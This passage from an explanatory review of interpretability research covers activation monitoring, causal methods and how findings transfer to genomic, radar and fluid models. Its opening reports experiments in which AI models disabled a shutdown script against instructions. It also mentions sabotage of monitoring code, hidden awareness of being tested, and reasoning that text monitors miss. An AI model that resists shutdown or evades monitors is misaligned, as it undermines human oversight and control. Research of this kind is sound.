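Pragmatists don't object to experiments. In another of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and could disable a script that was going to shut it down. It sometimes did so even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. To test this, they edited the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model then always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's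 Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion about priority may not explain their behaviour.

Proxy tasks have weaknesses of their own. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now", and then miss real deception. A commenter on their post objected that the greatest discoveries, such as Newton's and Darwin's, had no foreseeable use. The team concedes that this might be right and wants some researchers to keep pursuing basic science, but claims that too many already do.

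### Monitoring a model and investigating it

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the text may miss more.

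According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text has proved tractable. Anthropic now uses tools that do this as the basis for monitoring deployed models, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The natural-language autoencoder from the prompt-edit study is a tool of this kind. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation closely. It does not explicitly reward faithful or even understandable descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative during training.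 In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

A monitor can be useful without causal evidence. If a certain description reliably appears when a model is about to misbehave, it can trigger a warning even if the activation behind it plays no part in the misbehaviour. But the monitor must be very accurate when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose misbehaviour occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a monitor catches 90% of cases while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would raise about 90 correct warnings and 10,000 false ones. Such a monitor could help to choose which conversations to examine more closely, but a warning alone would be weak evidence of misbehaviour.

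Prediction is not enough for the team's other main use of interpretability, which is finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, such as recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security flaw into monitoring code. The model may have been sabotaging the code, or it may have been confused, and the right response depends on which. Even a monitor that had predicted the flaw perfectly would not show which it was, because telling the two apart requires finding out what would have changed the model's behaviour.

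### Do causal features predict better?

Critics of observation also argue that correlations are fragile. Joshi and colleagues accept that pragmatists can succeed by testing tools on proxy tasks, but say that causal analysis is needed to specify when that success should carry over to new conditions. The bracket study by Li and colleagues is a small test of this concern. In unseen training settings, the correlation between settings and rules almost disappeared, falling from 0.95 to 0.54, while the correlation between hierarchical heads and rules only weakened, from 0.85 to 0.73. Correlations can therefore fail in a new population of models, and how badly they fail depends on what the observer measured.

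In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues tested more directly whether causal evidence improves predictions. They tried to predict whether a language model would answer a given question correctly. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. The familiar questions use dollar signs and the unfamiliar ones use lira signs. The change of sign shouldn't affect the answer, but the model makes more errors with lira signs.

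For each task, the researchers started from an algorithm that earlier work had tested, and used distributed alignment search to find the activations that play the role of its variables. In the price task, these record how the item's price compares with the limits. They then made predictions in two ways:

- **Counterfactual simulation** copies those activations from the new question into runs on familiar questions that the model answers correctly. If the copied activations keep producing the answer that the model gave to the new question, the answer probably came from the usual algorithm, and the method predicts that it is correct.
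- **Value probing** reads the variable's value from the same activations. It predicts a correct answer when the activations lie far from the boundary between one value and another.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with probes trained on activations chosen without causal evidence. On familiar inputs, the causal features did about as well as confidence or slightly better. They were clearly better on unfamiliar inputs across five tasks. The best method, counterfactual simulation, improved the average AUROC there by 13.84% over earlier methods.

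Counterfactual simulation intervenes on the model for every prediction, which makes it an experiment, so its gain doesn't show how much causal evidence improves a reading of the internals. Value probing is a fairer comparison because it only observes the model after earlier experiments have determined where to look. It also beat the non-causal features on unfamiliar inputs. Both methods need a plausible algorithm for the task, and researchers had identified only part of one for some of the more open-ended tasks.

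These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because the two studies predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict which of one model's answers are correct, while Li and colleagues predict which rule each of many models follows. Li and colleagues could establish that heads and rules correlate only because they had hundreds of models whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs they could check. A company with a single large model has no such collection. It can calibrate a monitor on millions of conversations, but these only show how well the monitor works on similar conversations, and misbehaviour that nobody has yet seen may not leave the same signs.

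## Do the methods and findings carry over to other architectures and domains?

Most of the circuits described so far come from transformers trained on English text, and several come from GPT-2 Small alone. Researchers can reuse the methods on another kind of network, such as one trained on DNA sequences, as long as the methods run on it and give meaningful results. The findings carry over only if the new network also works in the same way as the old one. For instance, a researcher could run path patching on any transformer and discover that it has no name movers.

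### What each method needs

| Method | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Editing inputs | Inputs for which the candidate rules give different outputs |
| Gradient attribution | A network that is differentiable from output back to input, and often a baseline input |
| Probing | Activations, and a label for each input |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many activations from the same place in the network |
| Ablation | Separable components, and a replacement value |
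| Activation patching | Pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, with activations that line up |
| Distributed alignment search | The same as patching, plus an algorithm to test |
| Retraining | Training data, code and enough computing power |

A network is differentiable if calculus can work out how a tiny change in any of its numbers affects the output. Most neural networks are differentiable, because training relies on it, but the system around a network may not be. For example, no gradient passes through the database search that supplies related sequences to AlphaFold 3. Gradients are also awkward for DNA, because there is nothing halfway between the letters A and G. No letter means "absent" either, so the choice of baseline is somewhat arbitrary.

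Ablation depends on choosing meaningful components to remove. The standard parts of the architecture, such as single neurons and attention heads, are convenient choices, but Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that these often respond to several unrelated things, so ablating one may remove several functions at once.

Patching depends on how a network stores information about earlier inputs. Recurrent networks, including newer kinds called state-space models, read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a fixed-size list of numbers called the state. If a researcher runs a recurrent network on "The Louvre is in" and, just after the landmark, copies in the complete state from "The Colosseum is in", the answer will become "Rome", because the state is the network's only record of the landmark. To learn anything, the researcher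 has to patch the state of a single layer, or only part of it.

Probes are much easier to apply across different architectures. *GENEB*, a benchmark for models of DNA, applied one probing procedure to 40 models on 100 tasks. Even with the same procedure, the ranking of the models varied sharply between task categories, so the results did not establish which model had learned most overall.

### What counts as the same circuit?

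The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. If a developer retrains a transformer from a new random seed, there is no reason to expect the third head in a layer to do what the third head did before. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, therefore lists five ways in which circuits in two networks might correspond:

- **Function:** their components do the same job.
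- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** they sit at a similar depth.
- **Relations:** their components connect to others in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights or activations.

The comparison across model sizes and training checkpoints that Biderman and colleagues cite is evidence about the first three. In that study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points during training. On the task about Mary and John, name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every size that learned the task. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model continued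 to do the task.

Tigges and colleagues used path patching to check whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They measured what share of each step depended on the expected kinds of head. These shares stayed fairly stable through the rest of training, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer.

The match between models was only approximate. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, although larger models did. Heads that lower the score of a name already in the text hurt performance in GPT-2 Small but help in Pythia, where they lower the score of the wrong name. Knowing only what these heads do is therefore not enough to predict whether they help.

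All the Pythia models share a basic design and training data, so these results show consistency only within one model family. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can do, and they expect that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

Trott then compared retrained copies, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, and looked for heads that attend to the previous token, which are simple and probably useful to any language model. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in every size, though somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their depth varied more than their timing. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar pattern for heads involved in interpreting ambiguous words. Different seeds of the smallest Pythia model improved along similar paths, but the layer containing the key heads varied markedly. Trott measured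 only where heads attend, which does not establish that the models use them in the same way.

Comparing sparse autoencoder features between networks requires an extra control. Biderman and colleagues note that autoencoders trained from different seeds can learn different features, so an apparent difference between two networks may come from the autoencoders. Training two autoencoders from different seeds on the same network would show how much difference to expect from the seed alone.

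Claims about a head's position don't apply to a network without attention heads, but claims about function still can. For example, a state-space model might also find the repeated name and output the other one. Causal abstraction suits such comparisons because researchers can use it to look for an algorithm's variables in any kind of activation, provided they suitably restrict the alignment maps.

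Experiments on inputs need even less adjustment for a new architecture. Both BERT, a transformer, and ESIM, which has recurrent layers, misclassified HANS sentences, so the weakness was not limited to transformers.

### When may a result be transferred?

In causal inference, an effect is transportable if applying it in a new setting is justified, given how that setting differs from the old one. Joshi and colleagues say that interpretability research has largely not adopted the tools for determining whether an effect is transportable. Their example is a vector that makes a language model more honest on one set of prompts but may not do so on other prompts or in other models.

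The simplest case is one in which the settings differ only in how common some condition *z* is. Writing *P* for the old setting and *P*\* for the new one, the effect of setting activations *h* to *h′* is

*P*\*(*y* | do(*h* = *h′*)) = Σ*z* *P*(*y* | do(*h* = *h′*), *z*) × *P*\*(*z*)

Suppose the vector produces an honest answer in 80% of short conversations and 20% of long ones. If 90% of the test conversations are short, the overall rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. If 90% of conversations in ordinary use are long, the overall rate there is 26%. The separate rates for short and long conversations still apply in ordinary use, provided that length is the only difference from the test that matters.

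If the prompts change but the network does not, an intervention still has the same effect on any given prompt, so researchers can estimate its average effect by reweighting the effects they have already measured. However, ordinary use may include kinds of prompt that nobody tested, leaving no measured effects to reweight. If the network changes too, reweighting is not enough, because the same intervention may have a different effect on the same prompt. Researchers then need evidence that the two networks share the mechanism.

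Retrained copies provide some of this evidence, though less than it may seem. If nine copies trained from different seeds all have a mechanism, up to 28% of further copies could still lack it, at 95% confidence. Nine copies trained on the same text also provide no evidence about models trained on different text. Biderman and colleagues make a related complaint that general claims about "language models" are often based on models whose training data is at least 90% English.

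### Genomic models that miss the motif

Some of these tests are easier to run on scientific models. When researchers know the relevant law, they can calculate the correct output for inputs nobody has observed, as in the studies of orbits and protein binding. Even without a law, they may have measurements that identify the important part of an input.

Transcription factors are proteins that help switch genes on or off by binding to DNA. Each favours a short pattern of letters, called a motif, and databases record where many of these motifs occur. In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used these records to check five attribution methods on three networks that predict whether a factor binds to a sequence: DNABERT-2, a transformer; HyenaDNA, which combines convolutions with ideas from state-space models; and Nucleotide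 Transformer v3, a hybrid.

The five methods included integrated gradients and in-silico mutagenesis, which changes letters in the sequence and measures the effect on the prediction. All of them could run on all three architectures, but they often disagreed. Rank correlations between pairs of methods, averaged over networks and factors, ranged from −0.021 to 0.373.

The methods agreed more on the most important letters. For each pair of methods, the researchers compared the 20 highest-scoring positions, dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one. The best pair scored 0.494, which means they shared about two-thirds of each list, although Zhou and colleagues describe this as agreement on fewer than half of the positions. Two lists of 20 with 13 positions in common would score 13/27, or 0.48. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the methods measure different things,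 and the ranking of the many unimportant letters may be mostly noise.

The researchers then took the stretch with the highest total attribution and measured its overlap with the known motif, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives their results for the hybrid network.

| Factor | Reason for choosing it | Overlap with the motif |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif | Median above 0.5 |
| MAX | Long, clear motif | Median about 0.2 to 0.4 |
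| GATA1 | Motif of only about 6 letters | Median about 0.2 to 0.4, and near 0 for one method |
| SP1 | Binds in regions rich in G and C | Near 0 for most sequences |
| TBP | Binds in regions rich in A and T | Near 0 for most sequences |

These are poor results for anyone hoping to discover new motifs this way, and MAX was supposed to be an easy case. But a map that misses the motif may still describe the network correctly. The researchers matched sequences with and without binding sites by chromosome and length, but do not mention matching them by the proportions of the four letters. If they did not, a network could recognise many SP1 sites just by counting Gs and Cs, and a faithful explanation of that network would not single out the motif.

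A deletion test gives this reading some support. When Zhou and colleagues masked the highest-scoring letters in SP1 and TBP sequences, the hybrid network's predictions hardly changed, whichever method was used to score the letters. We would expect this if the network relied on the overall mixture of letters, but the methods might also have failed to identify the letters that mattered. Scrambling the motif would help distinguish these explanations, because it destroys the pattern but leaves the mixture unchanged.

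*Beyond Motif Localization* used artificial DNA governed by rules the researchers wrote. Five attribution methods located the motifs well but poorly reflected how the rules combined them. A biologist using these methods could learn which motifs matter, but not whether binding requires two motifs together or either one alone.

Few published studies would reveal such problems. Zhou and colleagues had a language model extract details from 3,575 papers that apply interpretability methods to genomics and related fields. In the extracted data, 86% of the papers used only one method, and 2.81% tested their interpretations with laboratory experiments. A researcher who checked 100 of the papers agreed with 98% of the model's answers.

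### A radar model and the Doppler law

A police radar measures a car's speed from the Doppler effect, a change in the frequency of the reflected waves. If an object moves towards or away from the radar at speed *v*, and the waves have length λ, the change in frequency is

*f* = 2*v* / λ

With waves 5 centimetres long, a person approaching at 1 metre per second changes the frequency by 40 hertz. At 0.3 metres per second, the change is 12 hertz.

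In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) asked whether a small transformer had learned this law. The network receives the positions of 53 markers on a walking person and predicts the radar signal. Its training data did not include speeds or Doppler frequencies as separate quantities.

The researchers altered recordings by multiplying all movement towards or away from the radar by a number α, leaving sideways movement alone. By the law, the frequency should also change by a factor of α. They computed the factor by which the network's average frequency actually changed, *m*(α), and compared it with the law's factor, *g*(α), over many values of α:

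score = 1 − Σ(*m*(α) − *g*(α))² / Σ(*g*(α) − *ḡ*)²

Here *ḡ* is the average of *g*(α). A perfect match scores 1, and the network scored 0.988. But the score compares the network's output with its own output on the original recording, so a network whose frequencies were all 20% too high could still score 1. The test therefore supports the claim that frequency is proportional to speed, but evidence for the constant 2/λ has to come from the network's accuracy on real recordings.

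Chen and colleagues also tested how far the agreement extends. The radar can measure speeds of up to 2.6 metres per second, and the highest body-averaged speed in the training data was 2.24, so they computed the score for values of α between −1.16 and 1.16, where a negative value reverses the direction of movement. Outside this range, the network no longer followed the law closely. The cause could be the radar's limit, the lack of faster training examples, or both. The valid range extends only 16% beyond the fastest training data, so the high score provides little evidence about whether the network can extrapolate to higher speeds.

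The law also implies that purely sideways movement does not change the frequency. Removing the movement towards and away from the radar and scaling the sideways movement produced only a small response in the network, as expected. Tests on language rarely have such an exact prediction of no effect.

To find which parts of the network were responsible, the researchers copied activations from runs on altered recordings into runs on the originals. Copying the activations of 9 of the network's 18 components preserved 91% of the score. Copying those of the other nine left the frequency almost unchanged. As a control, they copied activations for the same nine components from a different moment in the recording. The score then fell by about 3.05 instead of 0.09, so the effect depended on the content of the activations and not just on which components were changed.

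A linear probe predicted the markers' speeds with an R² of at most 0.213 from any single attention head in the circuit, but 0.761 from all of the circuit's heads together. The score fell by 0.35 when the researchers copied only the attention patterns, which determine how much weight each moment gets, and by 1.31 when they copied only the values that the heads pass on. Chen and colleagues infer that the network estimates speed by comparing positions at different moments, and uses attention to choose the moments.

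This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, but the experiment does not isolate the speed that the probe decodes, because the copied activations also contain everything else that changed with the recording.

Realistic altered examples are often harder to obtain for scientific data than for text. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" produces another ordinary sentence, but nobody has a recording of the same walk with only the movement towards the radar slowed down. The researchers had to calculate one, and the result may not be a movement that a person could make. They also changed the speed of the whole body at once and examined only the average frequency, so they did not test how the network handles a swinging arm.

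### Sparse features in a model of fluids

Polymathic AI developed Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters that predicts how fluids and similar materials move, and trained it on 19 kinds of physical system. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on one of Walrus's middle layers and obtained 22,528 features. They studied shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and curl into vortices.

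With so many features, the researchers needed a way to decide which to examine. They ranked them by how closely their total activity followed enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid is rotating:

enstrophy = ∫ |ω|² d*x*

Here ω is the vorticity, the local rate of rotation, and the integral adds up its square over the whole fluid. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over the course of a simulation. The researchers shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times to estimate what chance could produce, which gave a threshold of 0.30. But between 6% and 10% of all features (the paper gives both figures), well over a thousand, passed it. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that enstrophy does not distinguish the important features very well.

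The shuffled comparison was probably too easy to beat. Enstrophy changes gradually during a simulation, and so do many other properties of the flow. Two quantities that both drift upwards will be correlated even if they are unrelated, and shuffling removes the drift. Comparing each feature with the enstrophy of an unrelated simulation would be a harder test, because that curve drifts too.

Some features seemed to correspond to visible parts of the flow. Early in two simulations with different physical settings, the same ten features picked out similar regions, such as the channels between the sliding layers. Later in the simulations, this consistency disappeared. The researchers could not tell whether Walrus represents the later flow in a more complicated way or whether the autoencoder, trained on a single layer of the model, had missed the relevant structure.

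The study included no interventions on the features, so it leaves open whether Walrus uses any of them. With a simulator, researchers could remove one vortex from a flow, calculate exactly what should happen next, and check whether changing a feature in Walrus has the same effect. Comparing simulations with and without the vortex would be useful mainly over short periods, because a small difference spreads quickly in an unstable flow, and the two simulations would then differ in many respects at once.

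Knowing the equations does not reveal which variables a network uses to solve them. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face. It used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, instead of carrying digits as a person might. Similarly, Walrus could predict a flow well using quantities that appear in no textbook, which a search for enstrophy would miss.

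### Weights that looked random

In *Is the end of Insight in sight?*, Tucny, Durve and Succi (2025) looked for physics directly in the weights of a network that predicts how a thin gas flows past a grid of cylinders. The network is physics-informed, meaning its training penalised violations of known equations as well as errors on simulated data.

The standard way to simulate such a gas on a grid uses a matrix of mostly zeros, because each point interacts only with its neighbours. Tucny and colleagues hoped to find traces of similar structure in the trained network, but the weights in the first and last deep layers followed a bell curve centred on zero, as random numbers often do. They conclude that the network reached its answers in a way that has no evident link to the physics.

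The bell curves do count against the idea that the network contains a copy of the simulation's matrix, since a copy would produce a large spike at zero. But there was little reason to expect a copy, because the network receives the coordinates of one point at a time and its neurons therefore do not represent neighbouring places in the gas.

The broader conclusion does not follow, because a histogram of weights does not show how they are arranged. Tucny and colleagues argue that examining the layers together would not help, since multiplying random-looking matrices gives another random-looking matrix. That would be true if the weights were independent, but training adjusts them jointly. Shuffling the weights within each layer would leave every histogram unchanged and almost certainly ruin the predictions, so whatever the network learned about the gas must depend on the arrangement. A much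 better way to look for it would be to probe the middle layers for pressure or stress, then intervene on whatever the probes found.
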